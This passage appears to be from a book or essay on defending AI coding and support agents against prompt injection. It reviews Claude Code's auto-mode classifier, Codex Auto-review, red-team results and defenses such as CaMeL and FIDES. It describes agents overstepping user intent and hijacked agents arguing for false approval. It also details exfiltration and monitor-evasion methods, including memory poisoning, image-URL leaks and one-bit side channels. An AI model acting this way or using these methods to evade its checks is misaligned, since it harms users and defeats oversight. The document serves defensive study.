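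The classifier also checks the instructions that the main agent gives to a sub-agent, because a classifier watching only the sub-agent would mistake them for the user's request. Such a check might have caught the step in the Antigravity demonstration where Gemini told the browser agent to open the attacker's address.

### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds the tool outputs because planted text enters through them, and the classifier can't follow instructions it never receives. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the outputs. For example, if a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address and the agent follows them, the classifier still receives the user's request and the call that would send the passwords. It can refuse the call without knowing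 why the agent made it.

Claude Code also withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier, since a hijacked or overeager agent could argue that the user had already approved an action. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

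Withholding tool outputs prevents the classifier from determining where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. This matters most for attacks that only alter an argument. If the classifier can't see a customer's order, an email to the address on that order looks the same as an email to an address from a planted paragraph. Anthropic's documentation describes a partial remedy, in which a developer's software attaches a note to a tool result and the classifier treats the note as information from the application.

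By contrast, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewing model in Codex receives relevant tool outputs along with the conversation, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can therefore detect that the agent got a recipient from a web page, but the page's author can also write text aimed at the reviewer.

An attacker may still be able to influence Claude Code's classifier even though it doesn't see tool outputs. A hijacked agent writes the tool calls that the classifier reads, so the attacker has some influence over that text. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude. In a shared project, anyone who can change that file may be able to influence the classifier's verdicts, so the project's owners should review changes to it as carefully as changes to code.

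### What happens after a refusal

The agent receives a refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user again. Anthropic's March design ended an unattended run at that point because there was no user to ask, but according to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews.

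Letting the agent continue after a refusal makes wrongful refusals tolerable. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions and each mistake ended the session, a session of 250 actions would have a 63% chance of ending early. But continuing also gives a hijacked agent more tries. If each new route had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past the classifier, the miss rate Anthropic measured for data theft in March, at least one of three tries would succeed 16% of the time, and at least one of 20 tries 69% of the time. An agent's attempts at the same theft will probably resemble each other, so the real figures should be lower. A developer whose agent does short, separate jobs can avoid the problem by ending the run at the first refusal.

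### Error rates and their samples

Anthropic published three error rates in March, and Anthropic added results from two other tests in August.

| Published | What the classifier judged | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| March 2026 | Real actions that overstepped what the employee wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
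| March 2026 | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| August 2026 | The dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's fixes | Not given | 7% missed |

The 17% is probably the most realistic of the miss rates, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which Claude actually overstepped. It is also the least precise, since about nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

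The synthetic thefts come closer to what an injection would attempt. They included web requests carrying private data and passwords hidden in addresses, and many were disguised. But Anthropic generated them itself, and no attacker revised them after seeing which ones failed.

The step-by-step second look accounts for much of these miss rates. It cuts the share of ordinary actions the classifier wrongly blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. The higher rate would be too disruptive in a long coding session. But the second look also raises the share of thefts the classifier misses from 1.8% to 5.7%, and the share of overreach it misses from 6.6% to 17%. A developer whose agent takes few risky actions could reasonably skip it.

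Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting attacks into recordings of real coding sessions to test Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic changed the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, which is reasonable evidence that the changes did more than block the examples Apollo had shared.

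In the earlier invented example, a planted ticket leads to a theft 4% of the time without any check. At the miss rates above, an automated check would reduce this to 0.23% if it missed 5.7% of thefts, or 0.68% if it missed 17%. The human reviewer, who refused 13.6% of bad requests, reduced it only to 3.5%. An attacker can undo much of the automated check's gain by finding a kind of request that it usually accepts, because an average miss rate is a poor guide to how often the check misses requests the attacker chooses.

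### A person and the classifier together

Judging by the August study, keeping human approval alongside the classifier would add little protection. Anthropic tested the classifier on the same 1,053 commands that its paid testers had been asked to approve. The classifier blocked 937 and the testers refused 143, but the classifier had allowed only six of the commands the testers refused. Together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), against 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone.

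The testers and the classifier missed more of the same commands than chance would produce. If their mistakes were unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and models, and a second reader of the same command doesn't help much with those.

The estimate applies to people who answer a long series of prompts that show little more than a command. An employee who gets a few prompts a day, each showing where the data came from and where it is going, might catch considerably more of what a classifier misses. The study also compares the testers and the classifier only on dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often either would have blocked something useful.

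Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them for harm, and 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This agrees with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

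### The Trajectory Labs test

None of these figures covers attacks in which planted text has to hijack the agent and then get past the check. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to test such attacks. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each ten times against the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on 17 July 2026. A successful attack would have caused lasting harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud.

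| Model | Product and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| The same three models, on average | Claude Code, no checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, no checks | 19.03% |

Anthropic's heading for this result attributes it to auto mode, but the second row suggests that the low rate came mostly from the models themselves. With 720 attempts on each of three models, an average of 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160. There were none with auto mode, a difference that could easily be chance. The test provides stronger evidence for OpenAI's check, which cut the successes against GPT-5.6 Sol from about 137 to 42, even though the final success rate was higher than with auto mode.

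Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, and nobody revised them after seeing how the tested models responded. Attackers who do revise their attacks are usually much more successful, as Shade was against Claude Fable 5.1.

The ten runs of a scenario also share the same planted text, so they measure how reliably that text fails but provide little evidence about untried texts. If we count scenarios instead of runs, no successful attacks in 72 is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

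Both companies have changed their products since the test. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic notes that the new version could change them. Anthropic has added rules to the classifier, including one against requesting the credentials of the cloud machine the agent runs on. The test also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in either company's own browser extension.

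### Harm that the command does not show

Willison accepted in August that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He pointed out that the classifier had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubted that any version could stop a malicious package whose setup instructions direct the agent to fetch another package that steals data. The agent would be following ordinary installation steps, and the theft would happen inside a program that neither the agent nor the classifier had read.

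Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code, so outsiders can test it only from inside Claude Code (*Ajar*, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, has published the policy that its reviewer follows. In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the first independent evaluation of auto mode, using 128 requests deliberately worded to leave the limits unclear, which led to 253 actions. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because edits to project files skip the classifier. This result is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the researchers chose ambiguous requests. It suggests that the classifier is weakest where the user has said little about what is allowed.

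Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested something close to Willison's example. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run an ordinary tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task had a matching version that was identical except that the tool was harmless, so a check that reads only the command cannot tell the two apart. With no approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and with auto mode 62.7% did.

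Their alternative, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. The system saves a copy of the isolated container in which the agent works and cuts off its network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files change, which protected files the command reads and which outside addresses it tries to contact.
3. A model receives the user's request, the history, the command and a short report of those effects.
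4. If the model approves, the container keeps the changes. If it refuses, the system restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, harm on these tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The report on a command's effects also reduced unnecessary blocking. A model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. In one recorded case, the report showed that a script described as a software dependency check had read a file of passwords and tried to connect to the internet, neither of which was visible in the command.

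The agent in these experiments ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the actions, including those in auto mode. The experiments therefore test the designs, and the percentages aren't the error rates of Claude Code with Anthropic's own models. Wu and colleagues also didn't test against an attacker who knew about Caper, who could write a tool that behaves well until the trial run is over. Without network access, a command that has to download something would also fail unless the developer allows particular sites. For Willison's malicious package, the developer would have to allow the site that hosts software packages and watch for connections to anywhere else.

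### Can one model check another?

A check built on a language model may fail for the same reasons as the agent it supervises. In Claude Code, a Claude model judges the actions of another Claude model, and their similar training may lead both to accept the same excuse. The earlier experiments also suggest that models judge text partly by its style, which could affect the classifier too.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the main agent and the reviewer have different jobs. The main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. In OpenAI's tests with synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 99.3% of actions that came from injections aimed at running malicious code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers included deletions and tampering. They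 attribute the drop mainly to the reviewer judging the missed cases not serious enough to refuse. They also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

Withholding the planted text from the classifier, as Claude Code does, answers the objection more directly, and the study of testers gives some support to the idea that a narrow check can work well. But withholding the text addresses only one of the ways two models can fail together. If the user's request is ambiguous, for example, the agent and the classifier may both interpret it too broadly. A limit in ordinary software doesn't have this problem, because nothing in the context can change it.

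Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) covered the security researcher Johann Rehberger's report that he had defeated auto mode in about 80% of attempts. Willison agrees with Rehberger's advice, which doesn't depend on how good the classifier is, to run unattended agents in a container or sandbox with restricted network access, under monitoring, and with no credentials they can reach.

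Anthropic doesn't rely on sandboxes alone because they take work to maintain. Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Codex combines a sandbox with an automated reviewer when a user turns on Auto-review. Commands run in the sandbox, and only requests to go outside it reach the reviewer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the rest and refused seven, three of which ended with a question to the user.

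Claude Code now offers something similar for sandboxed commands, which have no network access by default. The agent lists the sites a command needs, and if the classifier approves the list, those sites open for that command only. This is narrower than leaving the network open, but the protection for any listed site again depends on the classifier's verdict.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on, and states in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Someone checking a single change to a payment system has more reason to read it than a tester has to read another prompt after a long run of routine ones.

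Users can set a rule that makes Claude Code ask before running particular commands, or one that blocks them in every mode. Telling Claude in conversation not to do something is less reliable. The classifier applies the instruction, but finds it by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long history.

### An automated check for the support assistant

Anthropic built auto mode for coding, where a trusted person types the requests. The bicycle shop's assistant takes its requests from tickets, so copying the design unchanged would be a mistake. *Ajar* reports that, in tests of Claude Code, auto mode allowed every call tried when the instruction for it was in the user's message. If the shop's harness passed tickets to the model as user messages, a similar check would treat a thief's request as the customer's authorisation.

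The shop's check should therefore compare each action with the shop's rules and the order, without reading the ticket. For most actions, this comparison doesn't need a model, because the harness's limits on recipients and records already make it. A program that enforces those limits misses a violation only if its developer made a mistake.

The emails could still repeat a false claim planted on a courier's page, and a second model could help catch this. The harness could hold each email and give it to that model with the order's status and a short list of rules, such as that no email may ask for money or give a phone number other than the shop's. This borrows Caper's main idea, because the model checks the message the customer would receive, not the assistant's description of it. The email may contain words the attacker chose, which could still mislead the second model, so it would be sensible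 to have an ordinary program look for phone numbers first.

The shop can tolerate a stricter check than a programmer can. At 120 emails a day, a check that wrongly blocked 8.5% would send about ten good emails to an employee. With the 12 existing prompts, that makes about 22 a day, which is under the cap of 30. At 0.4%, it would send about one every two days. Anthropic measured both rates on coding work, so the shop should measure the rates on its own emails before choosing. It could run the check on a month of past emails to count wrongful blocks, then on 300 invented bad ones, worded in many different ways, to count misses.

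## Separating untrusted text from private data and outbound actions

A person or a model that checks each action can stop a theft only after planted text has redirected the agent. A developer can also build the agent so that the model has access to little private data and no way to send it out. The model may still obey planted text just as often, but the attacker gains far less.

### At most two conditions in one session

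The simplest rule is never to let one session combine untrusted text, private data and outbound actions. A session is a stretch of work that starts with an empty context. An agent can read strangers' web pages in one session and private records in another, as long as nothing a stranger wrote passes between them. Willison considers this the only safe option for people who connect ready-made tools themselves, because no vendor controls which tools they combine.

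Stored memory easily breaks this separation. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an attack on ChatGPT that Johann Rehberger reported in 2024. A web page got ChatGPT to store an instruction in its long-term memory. The instruction then entered every later conversation, even though the page was no longer in the context. From then on, ChatGPT's answers included an image whose address carried the user's messages to the attacker. In Dongol's formal model, a harness prevents this attack if it treats loaded memory as untrusted text and blocks outside images and new memories for the rest of the session.

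In Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the company recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

The last property covers more than outbound channels, because it includes actions such as cancelling an order. The rules therefore differ for some agents the bicycle shop might build.

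| What the agent does in one session | Willison's three conditions | Meta's Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads tickets, opens customer records, sends email | Forbidden | Only under supervision |
| Reads tickets, opens the internal order system, cancels orders, can't send data out | Not covered | Only under supervision |
| Reads tickets, edits the shop's public pages, has no private data | Not covered | Allowed |
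| Reads only text from staff, opens customer records, sends email | Allowed | Allowed |

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the broader property because his own rule covers only theft. He soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as safe, when it can do harm even without private data. For example, a planted ticket could get the agent in the third row to deface the shop's website. Meta does state that following the rule isn't enough to protect an agent.

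Meta's rule allows an agent with all three properties if a person approves its actions or the developer has another reliable way to validate them, but Willison's rule has no such exception. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so an agent can satisfy Meta's rule through human approval and still have very little protection. Relying on approval is reasonable only if the person gets no more than a few well-explained prompts a day.

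Meta also lets an agent change its permissions during a session, as long as it can't change them back. An agent might browse the web freely at first, then give up all outside communication before it opens internal systems. Planted text may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send data out. This works for a research task that ends in an internal report, but not for the shop's assistant, which has to email a customer after opening that customer's order.

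### Fixing the plan first

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger any action with harmful effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so every design gives up some flexibility.

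In one design, the model chooses all its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. The harness allows only these two calls, in that order. Text in a stranger's calendar invitation cannot add a call, but it can still change what the email says.

Choosing an agent's tools in advance, but not their arguments, can still leave data open to theft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that tidies a user's files and commits to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Planted text could still get it to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

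### Reading with a model that has no tools

Another design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. The planning model can call tools, and a separate reading model without tools processes all untrusted text. When a task requires information from an email, the harness passes the email to the reading model and stores the answer in a variable. The planner uses only the variable's name, for example in an instruction to the harness to send a message to the address stored in it. Planted text in the email can make the reading model give a wrong answer, but the planner never receives that text.

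The harness can also restrict what the reading model may answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to send this month's invoices to the accounts department. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would have a separate copy of the model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly marked as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same result by sending a real one. The file can't affect how the other copies judge their files.

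### CaMeL and FIDES

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduces CaMeL, which combines a fixed plan with a reading model. Willison credits the paper to Google DeepMind and describes it as the first real progress after two and a half years of very little. The planner writes a short computer program from the user's request. For the schedule example, the program reads the calendar, has the reading model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss. Ordinary software runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the software checks the tags against a policy. If the program tries to send private notes to an outsider, the software blocks the call, regardless of what the reading model has written.

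CaMeL stopped every fixed attack in tests by He et al., but its completion of ordinary tasks fell by about 20%, and it used about five times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The researchers were comparing it with their own defense, AttriGuard, so they had an interest in showing its drawbacks. AttriGuard also stopped every fixed attack, while task completion fell by about 3% and token use doubled.

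Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. Every piece of data has a label with two parts. One part marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Data made from several pieces is untrusted if any piece is untrusted, and only people who may read all the pieces may read the result:

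readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

At the shop, the customer and the staff may read an order, and anyone may read the courier's page. An email based on both is untrusted, and only the customer and the staff may read it. The harness checks two rules before it runs a call:

- For an action with serious effects, the decision to act must come from trusted data.
- For an action that sends data out, every recipient must be among the data's permitted readers.

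A developer can require one or both rules for each tool. An email to a thief's address breaks the second rule even if the thief completely controls the model.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable, as in the two-model design. The planner can query a reading model about the variable or, unlike CaMeL's planner, open the variable itself. Opening it makes the planner's whole context untrusted, and the harness then refuses actions that require a trusted context.

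Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks planted a fixed text that named the agent's tools. The last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

| Agent | Successful injections | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no checks | 152 | 84% |
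| Ordinary loop, label checks | 0 | 42% |
| Untrusted text always hidden in variables, label checks | 0 | 46% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 50% |

FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary loop under the same checks. But it completed only 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, so a developer who switched would lose about two in five of the tasks the unprotected agent could complete. FIDES also did only slightly better than a planner that never opens untrusted text. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, handled the variables more skilfully and raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on travel tasks, so the loss should shrink somewhat as models improve.

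Costa and colleagues got the zeros with labels that fitted the attacks perfectly, because they marked a field as untrusted if some attack in AgentDojo used it. A shop would have to decide for itself whether a delivery note is untrusted, and could get it wrong. AgentDojo's scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after reading the runs. They discounted such cases if the harness had blocked the action, the policy permitted it, or the attack altered only some text. Still, the checks don't depend on the wording of the planted text, so an attacker who tries thousands of wordings gains nothing unless a label or a policy is wrong.

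### Counting approvals as well as lost tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like 50% against 84% overstate the cost. The protected agent in such a test gets no human help. The unprotected one acts freely, although in real use a careful company would have a person approve its important actions. They propose measuring

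TCR@k = the share of tasks completed with at most k approvals per task

so that TCR@0 counts only the tasks an agent finishes alone. By this measure, label checks have a benefit that the usual comparison leaves out, because the harness has to ask a person only about actions it can't show to be safe. Kolluri and colleagues found that even a basic version of the checks reduced approvals by up to 1.5 times without losing any tasks.

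The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening untrusted text when it doesn't need to. Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a careless yes gives everything in the email the user's authority, including any text the user can't see. The researchers counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would always approve, so their results don't show how well people would choose which texts to vouch for.

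### One ticket through the rebuilt assistant

CaMeL and FIDES both rely on a planner that reads a trusted user's request. The shop's assistant has no trusted user, because its requests arrive in tickets. If a planning model read each ticket, a thief could submit one that dictates the plan. But the assistant does much the same job for every ticket, so the shop's developer can write the program once instead of having a model plan it.

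Suppose a thief files a ticket about a late wheel order and includes a paragraph telling the assistant to collect other customers' records and email them to an outside address. The ticket form has a separate field for the order number.

1. The program opens the order with that number, using a credential that opens nothing else.
2. The program gives the text of the ticket to a reading model that has no tools. The model must pick one of six categories: late parcel, damaged part, wrong part, return, change of address, or other. The planted paragraph is now in the model's context, and the model may try to obey it. The theft fails here, because the model can't call a lookup or an email tool, and the harness discards any answer that isn't one of the six.
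3. The model picks "late parcel", so the program builds the address of the courier's page from the order and fetches the page.
4. The program gives the page to the reading model in a fresh context, and the model picks one of seven delivery statuses, such as "waiting for a corrected address".
5. The program takes the standard message for that status, fills in the details of the order, and sends it to the customer's address on the order.

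The harness limits the shop already had would also have kept other customers' records from the thief. The rebuilt program also protects the email's text. Planted text on the courier's page could previously get the assistant to tell a customer about an invented delivery fee, but now it can only change which standard message the customer gets. The shop no longer needs a second model to check each email for false claims.

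An attacker who controls both the ticket and the courier's page can choose among the seven delivery messages and the five other categories. The worst outcome is probably a false message that a parcel has arrived. That would annoy the customer, but the shop can correct it.

The shop gives up some convenience in return. The 12 tickets a day that used to need approval now go to an employee unanswered, because the program has no standard message for them. If each takes five minutes, employees spend an hour a day on them instead of about seven minutes.

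The shop could let a model write freer replies to questions about parts if that model saw only the ticket and the public catalogue, because it would then have no private data to leak. But a thief could file a ticket under somebody else's order number, and that customer would then get a reply from the shop's real address containing text the thief had shaped. The shop should therefore send these replies only to customers who logged in to file the ticket, so that any planted text goes back to the person who wrote it.

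### What planted text can still change

A reading model without tools can still help leak private data if it receives that data together with untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email assistant whose reading model drafts a reply from the user's recent mail. Text planted in the message being answered could get the model to hide confidential details in the draft, for instance in invisible characters. The planner then sends the draft as the user asked, using the right tools in the right order, so only the body of the email is wrong.

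Labels can catch this. A draft based on private mail carries that mail's restrictions, so the harness would refuse to send it to a stranger. But the harness can't distinguish a harmless draft from a manipulated one, so it also blocks the honest reply. In Dongol's analysis of a CaMeL-style agent, nothing leaks to an attacker who sees only outgoing messages, but the user's legitimate reply is blocked too. The shop avoids this problem by never giving the customer's record to the model that reads the ticket or the courier's page.

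Labels on data can also miss what an agent reveals by choosing between actions. In one of Dongol's examples, the program sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the reading model's answer. Both numbers are public, so either one passes the check. If the reading model has also read the user's private notes, planted text can get it to base its answer on them, and each run then reveals one bit. A hundred runs could reveal about twenty letters. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES blocks direct flows of data but not this kind of leak. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags a value with the choices that led to it, but Dongol's analysis doesn't cover that mode.

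Some tasks require the agent to choose its next action based on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks this way, compared with 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks. In many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Once the planner had opened the file, the harness correctly applied its rules and refused the payments specified in the file, even though the user wanted them made.

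Restricted answers can make some of these tasks possible. If a user asks the agent to schedule any meeting that an email requests, the planner needs to learn only whether there is a request. The reading model can answer yes or no, then copy the date and names into a variable for the calendar tool. A stranger could still get a false meeting added, but could hardly fit new instructions into a yes or no. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the version they tested, so the table doesn't include their benefit. Restricted answers won't help a coding agent that must work out a repair from an unfamiliar error message, because nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

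### Security compared with an agent that never obeys

The rebuilt assistant still reveals some private data to strangers, because anyone who files a ticket about their own order learns the order's status. The strictest definition of secrecy, called noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on private data, so the assistant could not do its job under it. Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, proposed instead comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same limits, but whose model never obeys untrusted text.

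Suppose that two runs differ only in their secrets, s₁ and s₂, and that the attacker supplies the same text in both. If the attacker sees different results, the agent leaks the difference between s₁ and s₂. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair,

the agent leaks (s₁, s₂) ⇒ the reference agent leaks (s₁, s₂)

The reference may do so in response to a different text from the attacker. For example, a user tells an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, and planted text gets it to send the calendar to someone who hasn't requested one. Dongol's definition allows this, because the attacker could have got the calendar with an ordinary request. If the planted text also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, the agent fails the definition, because the reference never sends the code, whatever the attacker writes.

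Dongol proved that one defense works for every plan. The harness withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives it back. The proof holds however the model interprets the text, provided that each injection causes a single call and that the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on the secrets or on the harness's answers. Dongol also worked out verdicts for 25 small example agents, and a proof-checking program, Isabelle, verified all the results. They lead to six rules for a harness:

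- Withdraw the tools no later than the first untrusted read. If the harness waits until the agent opens the secret, planted text can act in between.
- Control what the agent reads as well as what it sends, since a request for one page or another can carry information.
- Have people approve the exact call. If they approve only the use of a tool, planted text can use the approval first with different contents.
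- If the agent may send one email per run, send it before reading anything untrusted. Otherwise planted text can use up the allowance and block the real reply.
- Give tools back only in a fresh session.
- Don't let a refusal reveal what the agent tried to send.

A harness that refuses every call satisfies the definition, so a developer has to measure completed tasks separately. An agent that leaks a secret also satisfies it if the attacker could have learned the secret slowly without any injection. Suppose the plan has the agent tell a stranger whether a guess at a secret code is right. If planted text then gets the agent to send the whole code, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes some guess would distinguish them. Dongol points this out and offers a stricter version, in which the reference's inputs must not depend on the secret.

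A program can also meet the definition despite any flaw in the plan. If the shop's program emailed order details to whoever filed a ticket, a stranger with someone else's order number could get that person's details by filing one. The program would still meet the definition, because the reference agent would do the same.

Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. These include the shop's original assistant and coding agents such as Claude Code. The rebuilt program comes much closer to what the theory covers. It must keep its email tool after reading a ticket, so its protection depends on the fixed recipient and the standard messages. By Dongol's standard, a thief who manipulates the model that reads tickets gains nothing new, because the thief receives only messages about their own order, which an honest ticket could also have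 produced.

### Fixed limits or layers

Willison argues that any incomplete protection fails against a determined attacker, who will keep trying until something works. For data theft, he accepts only limits that hold whatever the model does. In September 2025 *The Economist* argued that AI developers should expect each part to fail sometimes and add redundancy, just as Victorian engineers overbuilt because they couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron. Willison quotes this argument and rejects it for security, where an adversary will look for the weak part.

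Companies that sell agents mostly combine several imperfect defenses and treat the remaining risk as something to reduce. When Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results, the company's Thariq Shihipar joked that the post should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". OpenAI's Lockdown Mode sets a fixed limit on outbound requests, but its security chief, Dane Stuckey, says it isn't meant for everyone. He recommends it to people at higher risk, who will find the protection worth the lost features. Meta takes a position between the two, calling its rule a supplement to ordinary security practice and researching automated overseers that could replace the human approval the rule requires.

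Tests with adaptive attackers support Willison. He notes that about 500 people competing for a $20,000 prize defeated all twelve published defenses in the 2025 study. In tests by He and colleagues, an automated attacker with full knowledge of several defenses that had done well against fixed attacks succeeded against them 29.5% to 82% of the time. It succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5, which is still far too often for a form that anyone can fill in for free. Adding layers of defense also reduces the risk less than the engineering comparison implies, because one message can be worded to get past all of them. EchoLeak got past three separate defenses in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

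Fixed limits have failed too. Salesforce's list of trusted domains included one that had expired, and Superhuman's included a domain that hosts forms anyone can create. Once someone found these mistakes, the companies could correct them for good. A model that resists 99% of attacks has no single mistake to correct, and a reworded attack may still succeed. This is the best reason to prefer fixed limits wherever a developer can state exactly what should never happen.

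The case for layered defenses is strongest for tasks that can't be planned in advance, such as installing unfamiliar software and fixing whatever breaks. Many people would also switch off a protection that made two in five of their tasks fail. For such work, the low attack success rates on recent models are a real gain, even though the Trajectory Labs attacks were not adapted to the models they tested. Willison had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026, and in August he wrote that he would love to be wrong. But he added that frontier models had become astonishingly good at finding ways through firewalls when they trust the source of their instructions, so he planned to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

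The shop should choose its approach to each risk based on how much harm a single successful attack would do. A thief can file any number of tickets, and the shop can't recall a stolen list of addresses, so it should rely only on fixed limits to protect the customer records. A wrong message about a parcel calls for no more than an apology, so a model that picks the right status nearly every time is good enough there.
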